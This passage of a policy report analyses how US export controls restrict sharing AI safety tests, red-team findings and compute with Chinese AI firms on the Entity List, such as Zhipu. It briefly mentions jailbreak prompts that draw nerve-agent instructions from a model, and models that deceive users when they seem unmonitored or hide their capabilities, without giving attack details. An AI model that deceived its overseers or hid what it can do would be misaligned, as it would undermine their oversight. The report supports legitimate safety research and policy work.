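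The two companies would have a better case for the exemption if they wrote a test protocol that other developers could use and intended to publish it. BIS no longer requires a standards body to be involved, and its definition of a standard is broad enough to include such a protocol. However, BIS created the exemption to protect American participation in international standards work, and it refers repeatedly to "legitimate" standards activities when explaining the rule. The companies would be taking a risk if they wrote a short protocol mainly to exchange unpublished code. Their case would be more convincing if the protocol had a public draft, a publication date and several other developers taking part.

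An American lab might also argue that helping Zhipu carry out the safety commitments it signed in Seoul means implementing a published standard, because the commitments are public. This seems like a stretch, because a company's general promises about its own conduct are not obviously rules for a product or process.

BIS's reasoning does not extend easily to safety work outside standards. American companies could tell BIS that they were losing influence over rules their own products would have to meet, but it is harder to say what an American lab loses when it stops sharing tests with Zhipu.

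BIS also accepted the exemption because the technology was low-level. Most AI safety information is probably EAR99 too, but perhaps only because BIS has not written specific controls for it. BIS listed Zhipu for its AI research, so it might not regard unpublished AI techniques as low-level when Zhipu is the recipient.

Even with industry support, BIS took more than three years after listing Huawei to extend the authorization to other listed firms, and almost two more to remove standards work from the scope of the EAR. In 2022, BIS specifically asked whether the authorization was adequate for AI standards. Its published response to the comments discusses aviation and wireless devices, but not AI.

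### The permission to report flaws to Huawei

One clause of the temporary general license also allowed people to tell Huawei about security flaws in its equipment, because Americans were still using it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019) described the license as a way to keep service going for existing Huawei phone users and rural broadband networks. Some commenters later told BIS that as many as a quarter of rural American carriers were using Huawei equipment.

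In March 2020, BIS asked the public whether to keep extending the license. It received 25 comments. The 13 from companies and trade associations supported the license, while the 12 from individuals and anonymous writers were highly critical. One supporter pointed out that several companies, including Huawei, have to work together to find a flaw, write a patch and test it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let the license expire on August 13, 2020, but kept a version of the vulnerability clause as footnote 2 to the Entity List. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) explains that the footnote would keep the license requirements for Huawei from hindering cybersecurity research and vulnerability disclosure.

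The table compares the original clause with the footnote's wording in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List; Correction* (2022).

| | Temporary license, May 2019 | Footnote 2, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Huawei and 68 foreign affiliates | Huawei and its listed foreign affiliates |
| What a sender may disclose | Information about security vulnerabilities in items that these companies own, possess or control | Same |
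| Required purpose | Ongoing security research critical to the integrity and reliability of existing, fully operational networks and equipment, as well as handsets | Same kind of research, but for existing equipment and networks that a third party runs for its customers, with no mention of handsets |
| Software patches | Separate clauses allowed some patches for networks and handsets | BIS let those clauses expire |
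| Paperwork | Sender had to write a certification statement beforehand and keep it | The footnote requires none |
| Duration | 90 days, which BIS later extended | No end date |

The footnote is narrow even for Huawei. It covers information about a flaw but does not mention supplying a patch. Its definition of a "third party" also excludes the sender. Read literally, a carrier that found a flaw in its own Huawei equipment could not rely on its own network to qualify and would have to point to another carrier with the same equipment. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this.

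### Telling an AI company about a dangerous flaw

Suppose the California researcher discovers that a series of prompts makes Zhipu's model give working instructions for a nerve agent, and she wants to tell Zhipu privately. Footnote 2 does not cover her disclosure because it applies only to Huawei and its affiliates. BIS included no comparable exception when it listed Zhipu, SenseTime and iFlytek, and it does not appear to have created one for any AI company since.

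The Huawei permission may slightly weaken her position, because BIS would have had little reason to authorize vulnerability reports if it thought they never needed a license. She could reply that BIS only wanted to remove doubt, or that a report on network equipment contains more technology than a report on what a chatbot wrote. Both arguments are reasonable, but she would be unwise to rely on them to send a detailed report.

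She could still describe the problem to Zhipu in general terms, and its engineers could look for the flaw themselves. If they couldn't find it, she would probably need a license to send them the prompts, and the model would remain dangerous while she waited for a decision.

BIS's reasons for the Huawei permission apply fairly well to AI models. Americans can download and run Zhipu's open models, so they would benefit from a fix much as the customers of rural carriers did. A flaw that helps someone make a chemical weapon could also harm people who have never used the model.

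A carrier can patch an installed router, but Zhipu can't recall an open model, so a private report might protect only users of Zhipu's online service and its next model. A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, including American ones, so BIS might worry about how Zhipu would use it. Limiting the permission to flaws in the recipient's own products, as BIS did for Huawei, would not fully remove that worry.

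BIS would also have to decide what counts as a flaw in an AI model. A series of prompts that gets around a model's safeguards is fairly close to an ordinary security vulnerability. A model's tendency to deceive users when nobody seems to be monitoring is harder to classify, and a permission worded like footnote 2 might not cover it.

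## Technical exchanges that need a license, and how one is sought

An American usually needs a license to give a listed AI firm unpublished technical help, unless a permission like Huawei's applies. The five cases below apply the general rules to different kinds of help for recipients whose Entity List entries cover everything subject to the EAR.

### Sending an unpublished evaluation suite

The California researcher wants to email her prompts, scoring code and notes to Zhipu's engineer in Beijing. She almost certainly needs a license, because the code is software and the prompts are probably technology. She would not need one if she published the suite first.

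Biological content would make her position worse. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that the EAR control unpublished information about producing certain pathogens and toxins, such as Nipah virus and ricin. If her suite contained any, she would probably need a license to send it even to DeepSeek, which is not listed. Information about turning a pathogen into a weapon can also fall under the State Department's separate arms export rules, which a BIS license would not satisfy. She would do well to remove the biology questions before applying.

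### Sending red-team results on the firm's own model

Next, the researcher finds 12 prompts that make Zhipu's model explain how to produce a nerve agent. She can probably give Zhipu's safety team a general warning without a license, but she probably needs one to send the prompts, the program that generated them and her explanation of why they work. Zhipu's ownership of the model doesn't change this, because the prompts and the program are hers.

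Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a model's answers during a test can also contain controlled information, and that sharing the results may then require authorization. The researcher should leave the nerve agent instructions out of her report, even though Zhipu's own model wrote them.

If the attack were already public, a researcher would not need a license to send Zhipu the link and say that the attack worked.

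### Helping engineers fix a safeguard

Two SenseTime engineers ask the researcher to join a video call about a filter meant to block dangerous requests. She sends no files, so the item is any technology she reveals during the call. She can explain published methods and say which one she would try first. If she describes an unpublished method from her own lab, she probably needs a license.

Ideas that come up during the call are harder to classify. Say an engineer shares his screen, and she notices that the filter reads only the first 2,000 words of a conversation. Nobody has published that observation, and it would help him repair the filter, so on a strict reading it could be technology. But he could easily have noticed it himself, so it is hard to call it "necessary", as the definition of technology requires. The risk from a remark like this seems low, but it is much higher if she rewrites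 the filter and sends him the code.

A lab that expects many such calls could give its staff a list of published papers and tools to draw on, which would make the calls less useful but much easier to defend.

### Running a joint experiment with unpublished code

An American lab and BAAI want to study whether training a model to refuse dangerous requests also teaches it to hide what it can do. They plan to share a private code repository for six months. The American lab would contribute its existing training code at the start, and both sides would then add new code and results.

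The lab probably needs a license for the existing code, which is an unpublished input to the project. The new results may count as fundamental research and need no license. That would change if either partner could veto publication, even of the methods alone.

The simplest solution is to publish the training code before giving BAAI access to the repository. If the code is too dangerous to publish, the lab could run it in California and share only results that both partners plan to publish. BAAI's researchers would then have to trust experiments they could not inspect.

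### Providing computing capacity for a safety test

An American lab could offer Zhipu time on servers in California to test a new model before release. Zhipu would upload the model, run its own tests and read the scores. The lab would probably not need a license to provide the computing power. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

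The lab would probably need a license if it also let Zhipu's engineers read its unpublished test code. If the engineers fine-tuned their model on the servers, the rules, read literally, would require someone to get a license before sending the new weights back to Beijing.

Sending Zhipu the chips themselves would require a license. BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that sending advanced chips to subsidiaries outside China requires a license even if the Chinese parent company is unlisted. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, summarizes the guidance.

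### What the November 2026 rule adds

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the advanced chips they can't freely buy. The new section 744.24 applies when a data center will use such chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Anyone who knows the chips will be used this way needs a license to export, reexport or transfer them.

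According to Morrison Foerster, a volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A safety test on 16 H100s would use about 2 percent of the threshold amount.

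A test that small could matter because the threshold applies to a combined total. If a data center in Singapore already rented 750 H100s to Chinese companies, renting another 16 to Zhipu would apparently take it over the limit. Data centers that share work as a single system count together toward the limit.

The rule also covers changes in use after the chips have arrived. If a London institute imported 1,000 H100s for its own research and later offered them all to Zhipu for a large test, it would need a license. It could not rely on the de minimis rule, which exempts items with small amounts of American content.

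Servers in California seem to be outside the rule, because chips that stay in the United States are not exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. BIS (2026) also described the rule as aimed at data centers in third countries. Wiley's lawyers think the rule greatly narrows but does not entirely overturn the older position on cloud computing.

The rule treats Zhipu the same as unlisted Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. BIS will review applications under it case by case, so a Singapore data center operator applying to serve Zhipu might face an easier test than the researcher applying to send a few hundred prompts. Zhipu's listing could still count against the operator's application.

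BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because it does not think they pose the same threat. AI safety organizations could use the comment period, which ends on January 19, 2027, to ask for a similar exclusion for safety tests. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to get a license.

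Chinese data centers are not an easy alternative. Among other conditions, BIS requires buyers of certain advanced chips in China to screen their customers and prevent remote access by parties that part 744 prohibits, according to the Federal Register. A Chinese cloud company that bought chips on those terms presumably could not give Zhipu remote access to them, even for a safety test.

The November rule also removed 4E091, the control list entry for the weights of very large closed models, but an American lab would still need a license to send those weights to Zhipu.

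### The five cases compared

| Exchange | Item | Recipient | Likely answer | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evaluation suite | Prompts, scoring code and notes | Zhipu's engineer in Beijing | License needed | Publishing the suite first |
| Red-team results | Working prompts, the program behind them and a diagnosis | Zhipu's safety team | License probably needed, except for a general warning | The attack is already public |
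| Help with a safeguard | Technology revealed in conversation | SenseTime's engineers | No license for published methods; license probably needed for unpublished ones | Where the advice comes from |
| Joint experiment | Existing training code, then new code and results | BAAI's researchers | License probably needed for the existing code but not for fundamental research results | Publishing the code first, or letting a partner restrict publication |
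| Computing capacity | Time on servers in California | Zhipu | Probably no license for the capacity alone | Sharing unpublished code, downloading new weights, or using a foreign data center above the threshold |

### Who applies, and what they file

The exporter normally applies, which for a file leaving California is the researcher or her employer. A London institute that wanted to forward a file it already had could apply for a reexport license. Applicants use BIS's online system, SNAP-R, to describe the item and its classification, name the parties and explain what the recipient will do with the item. For technology, they should also attach a letter of explanation.

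The application's wording still matters after approval because, under BIS's *Part 750*, a license covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application and its accompanying letters. Conditions can narrow it further. If the researcher writes that Zhipu will use her prompts to test one model for deception, the license does not cover training another model on them. A false or misleading statement makes the license void from the day BIS issued it.

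She may also have to persuade her institution. Berkeley Lab's *Steps and Considerations for Review of Transactions and Activities with Entities* describes how one US national laboratory handles visits, collaborations and sponsorship involving listed parties. Its export control office first checks whether a license is needed. Division leaders then decide whether the activity is worth the risk, and they generally decline. If they make an exception, staff draw up a plan to control access to technology and apply for any licenses in advance.

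The laboratory's guidance suggests asking about the risk of *not* engaging. A researcher who has found a dangerous flaw in a widely used model should probably start with that question.

### How the departments review an application

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application but can leave some types to BIS. They are particularly interested in recipients of concern, so an application involving Zhipu would probably go to all three.

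BIS has to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days of registering it. If the departments disagree at every stage, the individual deadlines add up to exactly that:

1. BIS has 9 days to check the application and refer it to the other departments. It can also approve it, announce that it intends to refuse, or return it because no license is needed.
2. The departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its legal basis, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.
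3. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. The chair considers anything the applicant has said in person at an open session.
4. A department that objects has 5 days to take the case to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days.
5. A department on the losing side has another 5 days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which also votes within 11 days.
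6. Any department that still objects has 5 days to appeal to the President.

The license review period pauses in several situations, such as while an applicant answers questions. It can also pause for a pre-license check, in which US officials try to confirm who the recipient is and whether it is reliable. If the Chinese government prevented a check on Zhipu, BIS would take that into account, even if Zhipu had been willing to cooperate.

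### How long applicants really wait

BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies that do business in China, gives the same figures from BIS's annual reports. It adds that BIS processed nearly 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023.

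Some companies wait much longer. In the Council's own survey, members reported applications pending for one to two years. Most said comparable applications used to take one to three months.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies surveyed 31 US exporters in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of those who answered the question about review times, 56 percent reported an average of more than 180 days. The median was 210 days for companies with China as a primary market and 135 days for the others. Several respondents said that BIS was holding China applications at the final stage while its leadership decided on policy. Respondents also complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports, which would affect a lab that wanted to show unpublished code to a visiting engineer.

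The survey was small, about two-thirds of the companies were in the semiconductor industry, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. The official average covers both easy and hard applications, and presumably leaves out pending ones. The survey's figure for China seems the better guide for an AI safety application involving Zhipu, although sharing a set of prompts is quite different from shipping chips.

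Even the official average wait is long by the standards of AI development. If the researcher had applied on June 16, 2026, the day Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an average wait would have ended on August 17, the same month Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. A 210-day wait would have ended in January 2027.

*BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, attributes the slowdown partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Two members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require BIS to decide on applications within 90 days and would have its reviews audited, according to *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*, from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. BIS's regulations already set that limit, so the bill's reporting and audit requirements might matter more than its deadline.

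### What a presumption of denial means for an applicant

Under a presumption of denial, BIS does not have to show that an export would do harm. This is difficult for an applicant who wants to send AI safety tests to Zhipu, because she can't prove that the company will learn nothing useful from them.

Overall approval rates don't help much in judging her chances, because they cover every kind of recipient, including companies in allied countries. BIS approved 85 percent of the nearly 38,000 applications it processed in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. BIS does not publish its decisions on individual applications, and the Export Control Reform Act keeps most licensing information confidential, so an AI lab could have won or lost a license for safety work with a listed firm without outsiders hearing about it.

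A narrow application probably has the best chance. The researcher might ask to send Zhipu the 12 prompts that produce nerve agent instructions, without the program that generated them. She could argue that a fix would protect Americans too, and that Zhipu would learn little from the prompts about how to build a better model. The departments might reply that Zhipu could use the prompts against American models. An application to share a whole evaluation suite, or to run a six-month experiment, would be much harder to justify.

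The researcher could offer conditions to make approval easier. For example, Zhipu might agree that only five named engineers would see the prompts, that it would not pass them on or use them to improve other capabilities, and that it would report back on the fix. Without a condition limiting access to named people, a technology license normally extends to the recipient's regular employees at the approved site. She would have to tell Zhipu about any conditions that applied to it. But BIS would have trouble checking whether a company in Beijing had deleted a file, so the departments might not rely much on these promises.

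For longer projects, BIS can issue a multiyear license that covers repeated transfers to named parties. This would suit the joint experiment with BAAI better than a separate license for each batch of code, provided the partners could predict what they would need to share. However, BIS can revoke any license without notice.

### Refusals and appeals

If BIS intends to deny a license, it must tell the applicant in writing within five days of deciding. The letter gives the legal basis and, as far as national security and foreign policy allow, the specific reasons. It also lists any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider and names an official who can discuss the case. For an AI safety lab, this letter may be the most useful part of the process, because the lab could learn which part of its material worried the government.

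The applicant has 20 days to respond. The refusal becomes final 45 days after the date of the letter unless BIS says it has changed its decision, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. The appeal goes to the under secretary in charge of BIS, so it is more likely to help with a factual mistake than with a disagreement over policy toward China.

### Asking for an advisory opinion first

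A lab that isn't sure whether it needs a license can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which BIS is supposed to provide within 30 days. If the lab only wants to know how BIS would classify an item, the deadline is 14 days. An opinion doesn't authorize an export, and a lab that is told it needs a license would find it hard to claim later that it didn't know.

Advisory opinions could be more valuable to the field. BIS's opinions on cloud computing guided companies for more than a decade. A group of AI labs could ask whether a report consisting of a failed prompt and the model's answer counts as technology. A clear "no" would make many license applications unnecessary and would also help people who would never have hired a lawyer to ask.

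### A parallel from biosecurity testing

American AI labs already face a similar problem when they test their own models for biological risks. Many leading biosecurity experts are citizens of Canada, Britain or EU countries. If a lab shows such an expert unpublished information about making a dangerous pathogen, even in San Francisco, that can be a deemed export.

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, getting authorization can take a month or more, while competition pushes labs to finish their evaluations within weeks. A lab can delay its release, exclude foreign experts or risk breaking the law. In October 2025, OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the obstacles to safety testing. It asked for general authorizations so that companies could test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licenses.

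Some of these experts need no license for the part of the work the EAR cover, because the EAR are more lenient about certain biological technology going to 43 mostly allied countries. China is not one of them, and license applications for exports to listed firms also face a presumption of denial. If labs struggle to get timely permission to work with British scientists on American models, they can expect more difficulty getting permission to work with Zhipu.

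Bloomfield and colleagues recommend clear guidance, faster reviews with guaranteed response times, and a narrow license exception for approved organizations. The exception might cover only people from low-risk countries and require screening, record-keeping and audits. Zhipu's engineers would almost certainly not qualify. Faster reviews could help them more, since BIS could give an AI safety application a quick answer without promising to approve it.

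The same authors see some benefit in the controls. A developer whose public model gives foreigners controlled biological information might be responsible for a deemed export, so it has a reason to test the model carefully. This argument is weaker for Zhipu, because refusing it a test suite doesn't make it test more.

### Penalties and General Prohibition Ten

Under the Export Control Reform Act, someone who willfully violates the rules can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties, even for accidental violations. The Act sets the civil maximum at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The government adjusts the fixed amount for inflation, and in 2025 it was about $374,000. Most AI safety tools are free, so the fixed amount is usually the maximum. BIS can also take away a violator's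 export privileges.

These are maximums, and a researcher who mistakenly emailed one harmless prompt would be very unlikely to face penalties close to them. But a long collaboration could involve dozens of separate releases. A lab that discovers a mistake can report it to BIS voluntarily, which usually counts in its favor.

General Prohibition Ten can make people liable for items they did not send. It forbids a person to finance, service or otherwise deal with an item while knowing that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it, or is about to. Suppose a colleague of the California researcher sends the test suite to Zhipu without a license, and she finds out a month later. If Zhipu's engineer then asks her to help him install it, she could violate the EAR by helping, even if she tells him only what is in the public manual.

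The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that funders can violate the prohibition too. A foundation could generally pay for a workshop with Zhipu, but not for a project in which it knows an American lab will send Zhipu unpublished code without a license. Before funding work with listed firms, a foundation should therefore ask what the partners plan to exchange and whether they have the licenses they need.

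## What has happened to safety contact in practice

The clearest evidence that US restrictions reduce contact with Chinese AI researchers comes from two major publishers of AI research that excluded people they could lawfully have admitted. Both reversed their decisions within days. There is much less evidence about safety work. Chinese and American experts still meet to discuss AI risk, but few of the known meetings clearly involve a listed firm.

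### IEEE and Huawei's reviewers

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a New York organization, publishes many of the leading journals in computing. BIS added Huawei and 68 affiliates to the Entity List on May 16, 2019. Six days later, IEEE issued guidance that kept Huawei employees from editing papers or serving as peer reviewers, the outside experts who advise editors on whether to publish a paper.

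According to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*, IEEE thought US rules barred Huawei employees from activities "not generally open to the public", including parts of the review process. This reading was too strict, because the EAR let authors send reviewers manuscripts meant for publication, and the reviewers' comments go only from Huawei to the journal.

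A screenshot of IEEE's instructions to editors spread on Chinese social media. The China Computer Federation, a professional society, said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. IEEE lifted the restrictions on June 2. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) told members that IEEE had acted quickly to protect its volunteers from legal risk and had then asked the US government what the controls covered. The government replied that they did not apply to IEEE's publishing, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*.

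The revised guidance from IEEE (2019) covers the staff of any listed organization and anyone the organization directly funds. They may speak at open conferences, review papers, sit on committees, and join technical email lists that are open or publicly archived. The guidance doesn't cover private conversations, and IEEE tells members to ask a lawyer about those. This gap matters much more to a safety researcher who wants to discuss an unpublished jailbreak with an engineer at Zhipu than it does to a publisher.

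IEEE settled the matter in eleven days partly because its size draws attention to what it does. If the organizer of a 30-person safety workshop decides not to invite anyone from SenseTime, there will probably be no leaked email or protest, and the organizer may never learn that the invitation would have been legal. The publicly known cases are probably a small and unrepresentative share of the total.

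### MIT's agreements with SenseTime and iFlytek

MIT had research agreements with two of the companies that BIS listed in October 2019. In June 2018, its computer science and AI laboratory signed a five-year agreement with iFlytek on AI, language processing and human-computer interaction, according to MIT News' *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek*. A few months earlier, the university had announced an alliance with SenseTime. The dean of engineering hoped the alliance would support AI research across the university, according to MIT News.

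After the listings, MIT said it would review all its relationships with the newly listed organizations, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Project Is Under Review at MIT After U.S. Blacklists Company* (2019). It is not clear how the review of its alliance with SenseTime ended. SenseTime said it was "deeply disappointed" by the BIS decision and was developing a code of ethics for AI (WorldECR's *Chinese companies added to Entity List for Uighur abuse role* (2019)).

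A review was sensible because joint projects can involve unpublished code and visits by the partner's staff. But the listings did not require MIT to end either agreement, since the EAR allow fundamental research with listed partners.

Wired reported in April 2020 that MIT had canceled its agreement with iFlytek that February, less than two years into the five-year term, after reviewing a planned project under stricter rules for funding from China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. MIT had introduced those rules in April 2019, six months before BIS listed iFlytek, so the listing was at most one reason for the break. Many people also objected to iFlytek's alleged role in Xinjiang, and would have without the List. Bloomberg noted that several of MIT's other business arrangements had already drawn scrutiny that year, which probably made the university more careful about its partners.

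### The NeurIPS handbook

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest AI conferences, and many AI safety researchers publish there. According to an analysis cited by The Wire China, Chinese institutions overtook American ones in the number of papers presented in 2025, and Tsinghua University contributed the most papers of any institution.

On March 23, 2026, the California foundation that runs NeurIPS released a handbook for that year's conference. In it, the foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organizations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a search tool from the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the Treasury office that administers sanctions (The Transmitter's *Neuroscience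 conference policy draws confusion, apology*).

Reports disagree about which lists this covered, and two accounts seem to be wrong. The Wire China mentions institutions subject to US sanctions "and trade restrictions", which seems to include the Entity List, but the tool searches the Treasury's own lists, and the Commerce Department maintains the Entity List. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page puts Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii on the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List. But Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS had already been rejecting papers from organizations on that list, so the new handbook would have changed nothing for SenseTime if it had been on it.

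The tool found these companies because they are on the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies. That list bars Americans from trading in a company's securities but does not cover reviewing its papers.

| List | Kept by | In the tool that the handbook linked to | In the policy after March 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List | Treasury | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Yes | No |
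| Entity List | Commerce | No | No |
| Chinese military companies list | Pentagon | No | No |

Read literally, the handbook would have barred SenseTime but not a company that was only on the Entity List. The case is therefore evidence of how a conference can misread US lists in general, but only indirect evidence about the Entity List.

On March 25, the China Computer Federation responded by calling on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to stop reviewing for it. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore who was not affected, announced that she would not review papers either. On March 27, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for technology professionals, stopped accepting funding applications from members who wanted to attend the conference. It said it would spend the money on domestic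 conferences, or on international ones that respected Chinese academics.

NeurIPS soon reversed the policy. In a statement that was still on its home page at the end of November (NeurIPS, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems*, 2026), it said the tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than NeurIPS had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication with its legal team, apologized and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. The restriction now applies only to the SDN List.

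The apology didn't undo all the damage. CAST kept to its decision not to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as academic achievements, which matters to Chinese researchers seeking promotion or grants. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. He also said national scientific bodies had asked the organizers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive.

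These few interviews from the weeks after the reversal don't establish how many papers the conference lost, but they do suggest that a four-day mistake can reduce contact for much longer. NeurIPS could not remove the remaining obstacle by correcting a link, because it was mostly on the Chinese side.

### What Zhipu has promised and published

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, eight months before the US added it to the Entity List. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) names 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. They agreed to decide which risks would be intolerable, plan what to do if a model came close to posing them, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The organizers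 also approached other Chinese companies, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025).

BIS listed Zhipu less than four weeks before the Paris summit. It is unclear whether the company has ever published its framework. If it hasn't, the listing doesn't seem to explain why, because Zhipu would not need unpublished American material to write one.

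Zhipu has since released some other safety information. When it delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the model's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks and evaluated it with help from vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models more permanently, by requiring organizations to register.

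The delay looks like the kind of precaution Zhipu promised in Seoul, though two weeks is short. An American company could have joined the evaluation without a license by running the model itself and reporting only the scores.

Zhipu also offered another model, GLM-5.3 Flash, on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name "Ox Alpha" before confirming that the model was its own. An American evaluator who tried private test prompts on Ox Alpha may have sent them to a listed firm without knowing it, which can still be a violation. Evaluators should probably avoid running unpublished tests on any hosted model whose developer is anonymous.

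DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed their own industry safety commitments in December 2024, with backing from a think tank under the industry ministry. Singer counts 16 of these companies as new to such promises, so the seventeenth is presumably Zhipu, the only Chinese company that had signed the Seoul commitments. The two documents have similar, and in places identical, wording. Both include red-teaming and openness about a model's limits. The Chinese version says more about data security and open-source models, while the Seoul version concentrates on thresholds for severe risks.

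Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. If so, a public document influenced the stated safety policies of companies that had never signed it, without anyone needing a BIS license. It is harder to know how much either set of promises has changed what the companies do.

### Company visits and unofficial dialogues

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was an important host of safety discussions before its listing in March 2025. A year earlier, it co-hosted a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. Some foreign scientists continued to take part in BAAI events after the listing. Bengio and Richard Sutton, another leading researcher based in Canada, both spoke at its annual conference in June 2025.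 But talks at public conferences are the easiest kind of contact to continue, and they are weak evidence of whether American labs still discuss unpublished work with BAAI.

Public contact can still matter. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It reports that AI safety gained legitimacy as a possible policy priority in China partly because prominent Chinese figures attended the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and signed an international statement on extinction risk. Neither activity would have required a license, even for someone from a listed firm.

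The best-known recent contact involving an American lab was with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization that does not develop frontier models. Concordia briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced*, summarizes a Politico report on the visit. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended a private AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

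The visitors talked about Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems. According to Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies take the risks. Zhipu's engineers could have answered the question about companies from experience, and no license would have been needed.

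Concordia AI may be able to relay some of each side's views, but it can't give listed firms unpublished American tests without a license. It also runs a public platform for monitoring the risks of advanced models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) announced a second version of the platform in July and reported that the platform's risk measures had risen severalfold. Independent testing in China could replace some of the help that American evaluators can't easily give.

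Chinese companies sometimes avoid contact as well. In July 2026, a US congressional commission on economic and security relations with China visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, its first such trip in seven years. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that the commission met officials and academics, but that several leading technology companies refused to meet it. The commission's vice-chairman said the refusals were themselves informative.

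That example is limited evidence. The commission advises Congress on the security risks of trade with China, and it visited while the US government was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. A company could reasonably refuse that meeting and still want to hear from an independent safety researcher. In October, Concordia AI reported on new Chinese export controls on AI, another possible reason for caution. It does not expect the controls to end the release of open weights, but they could make it harder for Chinese engineers to share unpublished work.

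Other discussions have continued throughout. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a "Track II" dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) on AI and national security since before the current government talks. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says mutual interest, rather than mutual trust, has sustained it. Participants can explore ideas before their governments have settled positions. This is useful for avoiding a military crisis, but it is very different from helping a developer repair a model's safeguards.

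### The government talks of 2026

According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in May 2024 and did not hold another for more than two years. The US added Zhipu to the Entity List during that gap, so the listing can't have started it.

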